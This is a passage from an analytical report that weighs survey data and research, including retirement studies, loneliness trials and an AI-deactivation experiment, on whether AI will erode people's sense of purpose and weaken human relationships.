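| Which statement about purpose and meaning | May 2026 | 64% | Not offered | 36% | 1.8 |
| Confidence that people will keep motivation and purpose | May 2026 | 46% | 39% | 15% | 3.1 |
| Change in identity, meaning and purpose by 2035 | July 2025 | 42% | 48% | 9% | 4.7 |

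Pessimists outnumbered optimists on all three questions, but they were a majority only on the one where respondents had to take a side. On the other two, pessimists made up 46% and 42% of respondents, both below half by more than their margins of error.

The forced choice produced the most pessimists but also the smallest ratio of pessimists to optimists. If everyone who was not confident chose the gloomy statement and everyone who was confident chose the hopeful one, then the 39% in between split 18 to 21, slightly in favour of the hopeful statement. The same calculation with the July 2025 figures gives 22 to 27. Real answers were surely messier, but people with mixed feelings or no opinion would probably split almost evenly, which would make the two sides look more equal than they are among people who have made up their minds.

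Surveys about AI in general show a similar pattern. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, which shows that pessimists can be a majority even when a survey offers a middle answer, at least on a broader question. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University, 55% expected AI to do more harm and 34% more good, leaving 11% for all other replies. Roser found more negative than positive views in all five surveys, each based on a random sample. The two sides were closer in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), where 34% of adults expected AI to make it harder for workers to flourish and 26% expected it to make it easier. Recent LLM users split evenly, at 30% each.

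Elon's figures can't show how much of the difference among 42%, 46% and 64% comes from the format. The wording changed each time, and only the July 2025 question specified a year. Public opinion may also have become gloomier between July 2025 and May 2026, as more people started using chatbots and AI improved. To isolate the effect of forced choice, Elon would have to run a split-ballot experiment, giving a random half of one sample the two statements as they stand and the other half the same statements with "both about equally", "neither" and "don't know" added.

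## Whether losing tasks to AI would mean losing purpose

In May, 64% of adults chose the statement that people will have less purpose because AI will replace them in most tasks. That hasn't happened yet, but millions of people have lost a job or retired, and researchers have measured their sense of purpose, so parts of the prediction can be checked.

In *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), the economist Daniel Susskind points out that new technology could leave people without work and could also hollow out their sense that life has meaning. The fear of lost meaning rests on an argument that goes roughly like this:

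1. AI will do most of the tasks that people do now.
2. Doing tasks that others need, above all paid work, is a main source of purpose.
3. Nothing else would replace it.
4. So purpose will suffer.

The argument depends on fairly strong premises. If AI took over only a third of people's tasks, or if people could get the same feeling from raising children or coaching a football team, most would still have plenty of purpose.

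### What psychologists mean by meaning and purpose

Elon's question treats "purpose and meaning in life" as one thing, but psychologists usually treat purpose as one part of meaning. Martela and Steger's *The three meanings of meaning in life* (2016) distinguishes coherence, the sense that one's life is understandable; purpose, having core goals and a direction; and significance, the sense that one's life has value and is worth living. A man who has just lost his wife may still have purpose because his children need him, even if what has happened makes no sense to him. A contented woman with few goals may find life well worth living without having much purpose.

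*The role of significance relative to the other dimensions of meaning* (Martela and Steger, 2023) introduced a questionnaire that measures the three parts with 11 statements, each rated from 1 ("not at all true") to 7 ("very true"). One statement about purpose is "I pursue one or more big purposes in my life." Among 300 Americans recruited online, the correlations between the three scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.79, so people who scored high on one usually scored high on the others. Elon's combined wording is therefore less of a problem than it looks. Still, a model with three separate parts fitted the answers better than a model with one.

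Martela and Steger also separate significance from "mattering", which is the value of a person's life to the world rather than to the person living it. For example, a translator whose clients all switch to AI might still find her life worthwhile but feel that the world no longer needs her.

Purpose also differs from happiness, although the two usually go together. In a sample of 171 people, Martela and Steger found a correlation of 0.66 between purpose and satisfaction with life. Squaring that figure shows that the two measures share about 44% of their variation, so many people could have much more of one than the other. For example, parents of a newborn are often exhausted and miserable during the night but know exactly what they have to do.

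Two other correlations in the same sample were higher, at 0.83 each, one with the feeling of improving other people's lives and the other with autonomy, the feeling of choosing what one does. Paid work often gives people the feeling of helping others while restricting what they can choose, so losing it could raise or lower their sense of purpose. Martela and Steger were surprised by how high these correlations were, and correlations from a small online sample can't show what causes what.

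Status and income are also distinct from purpose. A hospital cleaner can feel useful with little of either, and an heir with plenty of both can lack purpose. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) pooled the results of 106 studies and found that money, status and the sense of being useful to others each predicted mental health when the others were held constant. A guaranteed income could therefore replace someone's wages without replacing any status or sense of being useful that the job provided.

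### Whether AI will do most of what people do now

In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey on work, published in October 2026, 83% of American adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Far fewer worry about their own jobs. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers told the polling firm Gallup they worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. The two results are compatible, since a person can expect many jobs to disappear without expecting to lose their own.

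Some technology executives have made much bolder predictions. Microsoft's AI chief predicted early in 2026 that AI could displace all white-collar jobs within eighteen months, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within five years. Columbia SIPA (2026), Columbia University's school of public affairs, cites both predictions but finds little empirical evidence for timelines like these. It describes a growing gap between how widely companies deploy AI and how much AI changes their work. A task force of SCSP (2026), a U.S. think tank on technology and competitiveness, saw signs of rising productivity in the economy and some pressure on the occupations most exposed to AI.

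People may go on doing a task even when a machine can do it. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) gives an example from accounting. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated at least a 97% chance that computers could take over each of four categories of work, including payroll and tax preparation. In the seven years after their paper, employment in those occupations grew by 19%. One likely explanation is that software did part of the job, which made the service cheaper, so customers bought more of it.

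That example is limited evidence about the future, because older software did parts of an accountant's job and left people the rest. If an AI system could do the whole job, including any new tasks customers thought up, people would have much less work to move on to. Employment figures also describe the recent past, and AI is improving quickly.

People also do many things for reasons unrelated to who could do them best. They bake bread and play chess even though bakeries and computers outperform nearly all of them. Some people will want a human nurse or priest even if a machine could do the same work. AI is most likely to displace people from tasks that matter only for their results.

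How AI affects people's sense of purpose depends on which tasks it takes, not just on how many jobs remain. A nurse might spend half her day on records and half with patients. If AI takes over the records, her work may become more meaningful. If AI talks to the patients and she checks its notes, she keeps her job but loses the reason she chose it. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier research had mapped which tasks AI could do, but less was known about how workers see those tasks. The public seems to expect the worse outcome, since 62% in the October survey thought that most available jobs would be dull and unfulfilling.

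It is reasonable to expect that AI will eventually be able to do most of the tasks people now do, but it is much less certain that people will stop doing most of them. Labour market evidence from 2026 shows some pressure on particular groups of workers, which is far less than replacement in most tasks.

### How much purpose people get from work

In the October survey, 70% of workers said paid work was extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose. The figures were 81% for their role in their family and 64% for their personal identity.

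These answers show that work matters a great deal to most people who have it. Respondents rated work without comparing it to anything else, so the answers don't show whether it matters more than other sources of purpose. A father could call his job, his children and his church all "extremely important" to his sense of purpose. If he lost the job, he would still have the other two. The survey also asked only workers this question, so the answers leave out retired people, students and homemakers, who have to find purpose elsewhere.

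In another question, 65% of all adults agreed that people will lose purpose and dignity if AI takes some of the meaning out of their work, and recent LLM users were almost as likely to agree (61%). There are problems with reading this as direct support for the idea that purpose depends on work. The statement is conditional, so someone could agree with it while expecting work to become more meaningful. It also asks for agreement with a single claim, and people's tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised the total. Finally, the statement is about work getting worse, which might be harder on people than having no need to work at all.

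A question about motives is more informative. Of workers who use LLMs on the job, 46% said doing their job better was an extremely or very important reason for using them, and 22% said the same about a possible raise or promotion. Respondents may want to seem conscientious, but the difference is large.

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, went further by asking people what it would take to make them quit. The research organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs sorted the workers among them by what mainly attaches them to their jobs:

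- For 33%, it was the work itself: a feeling of purpose, the chance to learn, or a contribution to society.
- For 26%, it was pay and benefits.
- For 23%, it was the company of other people and a sense of belonging.
- For 17%, it was recognition and prestige.

About three-quarters of workers therefore had a main motive other than money, and the mix of motives was similar for high and low earners and for white- and blue-collar workers. But only those attached to the work itself, a third of the total, had a motive clearly tied to purpose, and even that group includes people who mostly enjoy learning. Someone who works mainly for companionship might be just as happy finding it outside work, for example in a choir.

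Jacobs then offered people a guaranteed income if they left their jobs, in steps of ten percentage points up to 120% of their current salary. Most would leave for an income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even at 120%. The median worker attached to the work itself would leave for 80% of their salary, compared with 70% for those who work mainly for the pay.

That is hard to reconcile with the idea that work is most people's main source of purpose. The fifth who wouldn't leave for any amount offered are evidence for it, but their refusal is only loosely connected with purpose. Nearly a quarter of the workers attached to the work itself refused 120%. Since a fifth refused overall, about 18% of everyone else must have refused too. Some of those people were presumably thinking of their colleagues or their standing, and some may have distrusted the guarantee.

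The results warrant caution because the offer was hypothetical, and people are not always good at predicting how they will feel. A person who quits while everyone else keeps working can change his mind and look for another job, which he couldn't do if AI had taken the jobs. The headline figures pool four very different countries, so they may not describe Americans well.

Google DeepMind supported the survey, and Jacobs is affiliated with both the company and the University of Oxford. As a developer of AI systems that might replace workers, the company has an obvious interest in evidence that people would be glad to stop working. Jacobs, however, argues that a basic income may be necessary if AI causes mass job losses, but that it could fail to make up for the other things people get from work.

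Surveys like these average across good and bad jobs. *Work Worth Saving*, an essay in the magazine *Plough*, attacks "work universalism", the belief that all work has some merit regardless of what it achieves or how it affects others. The objection is a good one, because some people do work that nobody needs. Someone who makes nuisance calls all day would lose wages if the job disappeared, but perhaps very little purpose. Work is an important source of purpose for many people and may be the main one for a minority, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main one for workers in general.

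### What people lose when they lose a job

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda concluded that unemployed people mostly don't find purpose elsewhere, even though they have the time, which suggests that paid work is hard to replace. During the Great Depression she studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile factory, had closed. The villagers had almost unlimited free time, which she and her colleagues called a "tragic gift", but they did less with it.

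Jahoda later explained the damage by listing what a job provides besides money, as Paul and colleagues describe:

- Time structure: a job divides up the day and the week, and people who have followed timetables since kindergarten struggle to make their own.
- Social contact: a job brings people together regularly with others outside their family.
- Collective purpose: people feel useful to others and part of something larger than themselves.
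- Status: having a job earns some respect, and almost any job earns more than unemployment does.
- Activity: a job sets goals from outside, without which Jahoda thought people tend to be idle.

People rarely take a job to get these things, so Jahoda called them "latent" functions. She accepted that hobbies and volunteering provide some of them, but thought only employment provides them regularly enough to keep people well. *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment* quotes her as writing that the unemployed "do not enjoy their 'leisure'" and lose their self-respect and sense of time.

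Paul and colleagues tested this by comparing employed people with four groups of people without jobs. The table gives the gaps, measured in standard deviations, which show how much individuals typically differ from the average. A positive number means employed people had more.

| What people had | Gap with unemployed people | Gap with students | Gap with homemakers | Gap with retirees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
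| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.36 | No clear gap | 0.56 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.38 | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Social contact | 0.39 | No clear gap | No clear gap | 1.05 |
| Status | 0.94 | No clear gap | No clear gap | 0.16 |
| Activity | 0.51 | No clear gap | No clear gap | 0.97 |
| All five combined | 0.61 | 0.18 | No clear gap | 0.70 |

A gap of 0.45 is noticeable but leaves a lot of overlap. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, about a third of unemployed people feel more useful to others than the average employed person does. Unemployed people were furthest behind in status, and the gap in collective purpose was half as large. Some of the difference may exist because people who already feel aimless could be more likely to lose a job or less likely to find a new one.

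Homemakers fit Jahoda's theory least well. They have no employer, yet Paul and colleagues found no clear difference between them and employed people on any of the five functions. On collective purpose, they scored 0.45 standard deviations above the unemployed. Paul and colleagues suggest that many of today's homemakers are on parental leave and still see themselves as having an occupation. That may be true of some, but a simpler explanation is that small children need their parents, which gives the day structure and a point. The data on homemakers are thin, though, and the combined gap could range from slightly negative to about 0.6.

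The people of Marienthal had lost their incomes as well as their work, so some of what Jahoda saw was probably the effect of poverty. When Paul and colleagues considered all the functions together, a person's financial situation was the strongest predictor of mental health, slightly ahead of collective purpose. The studies suggest that the modern welfare state has not solved the money problem, though Jahoda had expected it to.

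People who become unemployed usually lose income and status as well as a job, and repeatedly fail to find new work. The effects of unemployment are therefore good evidence of what could happen if AI puts people out of work and society does little for them, but they can't show that work itself is irreplaceable.

### Retirement as a test case

Retirement removes some of these complications. Retired people have also stopped working, but most have pensions, nobody expects them to look for a job, and people generally think they have earned their rest. If purpose depends on necessary work, their sense of purpose should still fall when they retire.

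Simple comparisons suggest that people lose some sense of purpose when they stop working. *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?* (Best and Hill, 2020) surveyed 558 people in Hawaii and found that fully retired people had a lower sense of purpose than those who were still working. Partly retired people did not differ from workers, so a little work may be enough to maintain a sense of purpose. However, illness or the death of a spouse can weaken someone's sense of purpose and also lead them to retire, so retired people could have less purpose even if retirement itself did not reduce it.

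In *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans followed 8,113 Americans who had answered the same seven questions about purpose at least twice between 2006 and 2016. Americans can first claim Social Security, the public pension, at 62, and can claim it in full between 65 and 67, depending on their year of birth. People can't choose when they reach these ages, and little else changes when they do. A jump in purpose at these ages, beyond what gradual ageing would produce, is therefore probably an effect of retiring.

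The method scales up a small average change to estimate the effect of retiring. Reaching 62 raised the probability of being retired by about 17 percentage points. Suppose average purpose among everyone who reached that age rose by 0.054 standard deviations, and only the additional retirees changed. Their purpose would then have risen by 0.054/0.17, or about 0.32 standard deviations. The actual calculation used both age thresholds at once and tracked changes within each person.

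The results depended heavily on the method. In the simple comparison, retired people scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on purpose than working people. In comparisons of the same person over time, the difference shrank to 0.08. In the analysis that used pension ages as a natural experiment, retirement raised purpose by 0.32. The confidence interval for that estimate runs from 0.07 to 0.57, so the direction is clearer than the size. The estimated gain was 0.37 in the first four years after retirement and 0.20 in the next four, though the later estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

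The estimate applies only to people who retired *because* they had reached a pension age. Those who retired at 62 for this reason were 44% less likely than the whole sample to have been highly satisfied with their jobs, and 36% less likely to have a college degree. Yemiscigil and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from poorer people leaving unsatisfying jobs. That is plausible, but they showed only who retired at the threshold and didn't measure the gains of satisfied and dissatisfied workers separately. Someone who would have lost purpose by retiring at 62, such as a surgeon who loves operating, might have kept working, and the estimate would then exclude them.

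Retirees' accounts support the distinction. In interviews for *Technological Change in the Retirement Transition and the Implications for Cybersecurity Vulnerability*, one person who had always defined herself by her work said "I am JUST retired". Another, who had disliked his job for years, said he had lost a part of his identity that he hadn't liked anyway.

Paul and colleagues found that retirees score well below workers on collective purpose, which seems to contradict the idea that retirement raises purpose. The limits of their simple comparison between groups may partly explain the conflict. But the two studies also measured different things. Collective purpose is the feeling of being useful to others, while the questions in the retirement study were about having goals and direction. A retired bus driver who now has time to restore a boat may have gained direction but lost the feeling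 that people depend on him.

Some people may also not mind losing purpose. Best, Pfund and colleagues (2021), in *Older Adults Place Greater Importance on a Purposeful Retirement*, note that some people lose purpose after retiring and others don't, and that some consider a purpose in retirement unnecessary.

Other things can replace work as a source of purpose. Many people have found a replacement, or at least have been better off after leaving a job they didn't like. It is less clear how far this applies to people who lose their jobs to AI. A 35-year-old in that position has no pension and perhaps fifty years to fill. Unless her income is secure and other people stop expecting her to find a job, her situation is closer to unemployment than to retirement.

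### Philosophers on life without necessary work

Social scientists can study people who stop working while others keep working. Some philosophers have asked what would be worth doing if machines did everything that needed doing, including research, nursing and government.

Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people who no longer needed to work would play games. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but uses a club because it wouldn't be golf without the difficulty. In Suits's utopia, machines provide every good on demand, so all obstacles are unnecessary. Someone who wants to build a house or make a scientific discovery can still do it without the machines, but they would be playing a game.

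John Danaher builds on this in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks most paid work is bad for people because it dominates their time and is often insecure and unfair, and he would be glad to see it go. But he worries that automation could cut the link between what people do and the good things that happen in the world, in science and public life as well as in jobs. He would prefer that people give up on being needed and build their lives around low-stakes activities, such as games, in which they could still develop real skill, friendship and virtue.

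Thomas Hurka's *Games and the Good* (2006) partly answers the objection that games are trivial. It argues that a game's value lies in achieving something difficult, and that a trivial goal doesn't make it less difficult. By that standard, climbing a mountain has real worth even though a helicopter could reach the top. But curing a disease is valuable for its result as well as its difficulty. A world of games would lose the value of such results, so even on Hurka's account something would be missing.

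Suits raised a more practical objection. Near the end of his book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which most people in utopia can't bear the thought that they are only playing. They don't find life worth living unless they believe they are doing something useful. This is close to Jahoda's claim about collective purpose. A chess league could provide her other four functions, with weekly fixtures, regular opponents, rankings and something to practise for, but it is less clear that it could make its members feel useful, except to one another.

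Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) extends the worry to leisure. If a pill kept people as fit as exercise does, they would have much less reason to go to the gym, and parents would face uncomfortable questions if a robot were better at bringing up children. Bostrom still thinks some purposes would survive, because some things count only if a particular person does them. A machine can't honour a family tradition for someone, or keep their promise to a friend in the way that matters to the friend. People could also set themselves artificial goals and take them seriously.

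Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* instead draws its evidence from 18th-century aristocrats, who didn't work for pay or look to work for meaning. Life at court revolved around relationships, which the essay predicts are what people will have left once robots do everything else. The example shows that a whole class of people can live without jobs and not think their lives pointless. But some aristocrats governed or fought in wars, as the essay acknowledges, and all of them enjoyed a rank that not everyone can have, because it depended on most other people being below them.

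Bostrom's point about promises and traditions seems the best reason to doubt that purpose would vanish, because it doesn't require people to fool themselves or to stop caring about being useful. People would still need one another for some things, though it is uncertain whether those things could fill as much of a life as a job does now. In Marienthal, a whole community lost its work at once and did badly, even with no employed neighbours to envy, but its people were also poor. Retired Americans mostly have enough to live on, but they live among people who still work. In the future that Suits, Danaher and Bostrom describe, people would lose their work together, as in Marienthal, but would be more financially secure than pensioners, so neither group is a close guide to it.

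## Whether AI weakens bonds between people

Rainie and Anderson report that 69% of all American adults said AI will weaken human-to-human bonds, 33% a lot and 36% somewhat. Weaker bonds could make it harder for people to find purpose in their families and friends if AI takes over much of the work that now provides it.

Pessimists are more clearly a majority on AI's effect on social bonds than on its effect on human purpose, where their share fell below half whenever people could take a middle position. In October 2025, SSRS and the Project Liberty Institute asked how more use of AI would affect people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and 56% of Americans expected harm (Edison Research, 2025). Among adults under 30, 61% expected harm and 12% expected improvement, so at least a quarter took neither side. Elon's July 2025 survey also offered several ways to avoid taking a side, and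 55% still expected mostly negative change in social and emotional intelligence. In January 2025, 63% of LLM users also thought the models were likely to cause social isolation.

"Weaker bonds" could mean at least three things:

- Less time together: people see or speak to each other less often.
- Less closeness: people confide in each other less, or count on each other less.
- More loneliness: people feel they have less company, or worse company, than they want.

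Closeness, loneliness and time spent with other people don't always change together. A couple might spend every evening on the same sofa but take their worries to ChatGPT, so they would become less close without spending less time together. A widower who talks to a bot every night might feel less lonely but also stop going to his bowling club. If researchers measured only his loneliness, they would conclude that the bot had helped him, while his friends at the club might say it had weakened a bond.

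### Four ways chatbots and loneliness could be linked

Imagine a student who has just moved to a new city, feels lonely and often talks to a chatbot. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The bot displaces people. She asks it how to cook rice instead of asking her flatmate, and the two of them never get talking.
- The bot fills a gap. At two in the morning she has nobody else to talk to, and the bot is better than nothing.
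- The bot helps her deal with others. She practises an awkward apology on it and then makes the apology in person.
- Lonely people seek bots out. She was lonely before she opened the app, and using it makes no difference either way.

All four could be true of different people, or of the same person on different days. They do predict different evidence, though.

| Explanation | Survey at one point in time | If people start using a bot | If people stop |
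|---|---|---|---|
| The bot displaces people | Users are lonelier | Less contact, more loneliness | More contact, less loneliness |
| The bot fills a gap | Users are lonelier | Less loneliness, similar contact | More loneliness, similar contact |
| The bot helps with other people | Users are no lonelier, or less lonely | More contact or closeness | Less contact or closeness |
| Lonely people seek bots out | Users are lonelier | No change | No change |

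A single survey can't distinguish displacement from gap-filling or from lonely people seeking bots out, because users would be lonelier than other people in all three cases. Following the same people for months helps researchers see whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first, but something else, such as a break-up, could cause both. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers decide at random who uses a chatbot.

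### Who uses AI for company

YouGov screened U.S. internet users for Elon's survey, and 27% qualified as what the survey calls AI companion users. Elon University (2026) announced this as the share who have "significant emotional or social interactions" with LLMs.

The definition was much broader than that. Rainie and Husser counted anyone who used LLMs at least occasionally and had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of the seven was to amuse or entertain themselves, so a man who once asked ChatGPT for a limerick about his dog could qualify. Entertainment was also by far the most common of the seven. Multiplying each figure by 27% gives a rough share of all adult internet users:

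| Purpose in the past six months | AI companion users | All adult internet users |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| Company when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Roleplaying situations they might face | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

Pew's figures look much lower because Elon's definition is broader. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) reports that 10% of adults in Pew's February 2026 survey said they use chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Elon's figures for the closest uses are similar, even though the surveys used different kinds of panel. Among internet users, 9% discuss their feelings with AI and 5% use it for company when lonely. Most of the gap between Elon's 27% and Pew's 10% comes from people who use AI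 for fun or for personal advice.

Question wording also affects how many people appear to consider AI a friend. When asked directly whether their AI was a friend, 31% of companion users said yes, 53% said no and 15% said it was more complicated. But when Rainie and Husser asked the same people to choose among three descriptions of the relationship, 45% said AI was just a tool, like a search engine or calculator, 38% said it was mostly a tool but they sometimes had friendly conversations with it, and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. Many people who call their chatbot a friend apparently prefer "mostly a tool" when they can choose it. Those who see AI as a friend make up about 8% of adult internet users by the first question and about 5% by the second.

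Of the companion users, 59% would rather talk with friends or family, 27% value both about equally and 11% would rather talk to AI. That 11% is about 3% of adult internet users. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% of companion users would miss it a lot and 36% wouldn't miss it at all.

Elon's respondents gave examples of all four explanations. Many used AI to get on better with other people. For example, 53% turned to it for advice on difficult situations with others, and one had asked how to communicate with a nine-year-old grandson. Others used it to make up for a lack of company. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 38% sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone, and one respondent, isolated by poor health, relied on it for their social needs.

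Less sociable people also seem to seek out emotional conversations with AI. Among the least sociable companion users, 29% had used AI when they felt lonely, compared with 15% of the most sociable, and 39% had used it to discuss their feelings, compared with 30%. But the least sociable didn't use chatbots more often overall, as about a third of each group used one daily (32% and 34%).

Displacement is harder to spot in people's answers, because people rarely notice a conversation that didn't happen. Only 7% said their bot at times makes them feel lonely, and 6% said it at times discourages them from talking with other people. These low figures are reassuring about bots that actively come between people, but not about quieter displacement. More companion users, 39%, have told AI things they wouldn't tell other people. One wrote that she argues with her boyfriend about how often to have sex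 and takes the subject to ChatGPT, never to her friends. ChatGPT may have taken the place of a friend she would otherwise have confided in, or it may have filled a gap because she might otherwise have told nobody.

### What people notice in their own lives

Most Americans don't think chatbots have affected their own relationships. In a poll of 504 adults on 11 May 2026, Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't change their sense of social connection* (2026) found that 47% had noticed no change in their sense of social connection from using chatbots. Another 16% said it had got worse, 10% said it had got better, and 26% had never used a chatbot. Among users alone, about 64% reported no change, 22% said it had got worse and 14% said it had got better.

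"Worse" leads "better" by 6 percentage points, and the margin of error on that lead is a little under 5, so the difference is probably real but could be small. Gottfried and colleagues found that the most common answer was that chatbots neither help nor hurt relationships. Users in Elon's main survey were slightly positive about AI's effect on their social skills.

These answers are evidence that chatbots have not yet done obvious harm to most users' social lives. They are weaker evidence about gradual change, because users can't observe how sociable they would have been without a chatbot.

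### The Gallup study of young people

In the largest recent study of AI and loneliness, Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The news site 404 Media (2026) described the results in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. 33% of respondents had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than those who didn't.

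Young people who are already lonely have more reason to try an AI friend, and that alone would produce this result even if AI friends made no one lonely. So would anything that causes both loneliness and the use of AI friends, such as moving school, social anxiety, or parents who work nights. Pooling answers from the 16 countries could also produce a link that doesn't exist within any one country, if loneliness and AI companions both happened to be more common in some of them.

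Gallup's other figures show that most young people who used AI as a companion also had a strong in-person friendship. Having no friends at all, a popular explanation for such use, therefore can't account for most of it. About 93% of the respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the other 7% had used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of the 33% who had, so at least three-quarters of those who used AI this way had such a friendship. Their AI use might still be taking time away from their friends, or helping them through arguments with their friends.

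### Trials that gave people a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports the best-known early trial, a collaboration between OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

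The groups' results didn't clearly differ, but people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less with other people and depended on the chatbot more. The researchers randomised only the type of use and let participants decide how long to chat, so this link isn't a randomised finding, though newspapers often present it as one. It has the same weakness as Gallup's, since lonely people may have chatted more. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial couldn't show whether they would have been better or worse off without it.

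SmarterArticles' blog post *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a newer trial by researchers at the University of British Columbia that included such a comparison. Ruo-Ning Li, a doctoral candidate in psychology, and her colleagues recruited nearly 300 students in their first semester, when many people are lonely. For two weeks, some students texted another first-year they had never met. Others chatted every day with an AI companion that the researchers had designed to be warm, attentive and supportive. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a private journal. All the students filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire at the start and the end.

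Only the students who texted a person became measurably less lonely. Those who used the AI companion did no better than those who kept a journal. This counts against the idea that a bot can substitute for human company, at least for new students over two weeks. There was also no sign that the bot made anyone lonelier, so the result doesn't support the claim that bots do direct harm.

However, the trial was probably too small to detect a modest benefit or harm. If each group had about 100 students, a simple comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Adjusting for the students' initial loneliness might lower the difference detectable at that rate to around 0.3.

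The result also matters because a student who spends an evening with a bot could have spent it texting a classmate. If the classmate would have made her less lonely and the bot doesn't, choosing the bot leaves her lonelier than she could have been, even though the bot itself does no harm. How much she loses depends on whether she would really have texted the classmate. The researchers assigned a partner to each student in the human group, so those students were spared the hardest part of making a friend.

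An earlier set of experiments seems to contradict the Canadian trial. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2026) found that talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos. The most likely explanation is that De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt around the time of a conversation, while the Canadian students reported their loneliness before and after two weeks. Someone can feel better after each conversation without becoming less lonely over a longer period.

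Elon's companion users reported the same short-term relief. After interacting with AI, 77% often or sometimes felt better and 65% felt comforted, while 16% often or sometimes felt worse. These feelings are poor evidence about whether people's relationships are getting stronger.

### A trial that took AI away

People mostly don't use chatbots for company. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. If AI weakens bonds across society, it may therefore do so more through ordinary uses, such as recipes, emails and shopping advice, than through AI friends. Zhao and colleagues tested this by paying people to stop using AI altogether.

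The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and ran the experiment between May and July 2026. They randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including those sent from their phone. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

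The people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. If the two groups had started out equally lonely, a randomly chosen person from the two-week group would have ended up less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

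The trial measured all three senses of "weaker bonds":

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI, in standard deviations | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|
| How often people interacted in person | 0.18 more | Yes |
| Number of people they dealt with each day | 0.15 more | Yes |
| Time spent socialising each day | 0.13 more | No, but the gap grew over the two weeks |
| Feeling of social support | 0.10 more | Yes |
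| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 more | No |
| Loneliness | 0.10 less | Yes |

Giving up AI had no clear effect on people's mood or general well-being. It also didn't noticeably change how much time they spent working, which is evidence against the hopeful theory that AI gets people's work done faster and frees them to see their friends. If the theory were right, people who gave up AI should have had less time for others.

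If AI use displaces human contact, people who stop using it should have more contact with others and feel less lonely. Some participants described this happening when they asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using a chatbot. Even a question about shopping can start a conversation about something else.

The written answers also suggest that turning to people instead of AI explains only part of the effect. When asked how their social interactions had changed, only 8% of the two-week group mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Another 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices, and 42% said their social interactions had changed little or not at all. Giving up any absorbing app might free up time and reduce distractions, and earlier experiments found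 that people who gave up social media also did more offline. A trial in which one group gave up AI and another gave up, say, online video for the same payment would show how much of the effect is specific to AI.

There are several reasons to be careful with the result:

- Participants knew which group they were in. People who have just given up AI for a study about their social life may make more effort to see friends, or report their social life more favourably. Making everyone give up AI for at least a day reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.
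- More people dropped out of the one-day group. Only 74% of them finished the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group, probably because they stood to earn about $6 for abstaining and the others stood to earn $80. If lonely people in the two-week group were more likely to drop out than lonely people in the one-day group, the effect would look bigger than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the dropouts and got similar results, but no adjustment can fully correct for reasons they didn't measure.
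- Some people cheated. Of those who finished, 81% of the two-week group fully complied. This would normally make the measured effect smaller than the real one.
- All the participants were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who are more attached to their chatbots, or who need them for work, might have reacted differently.

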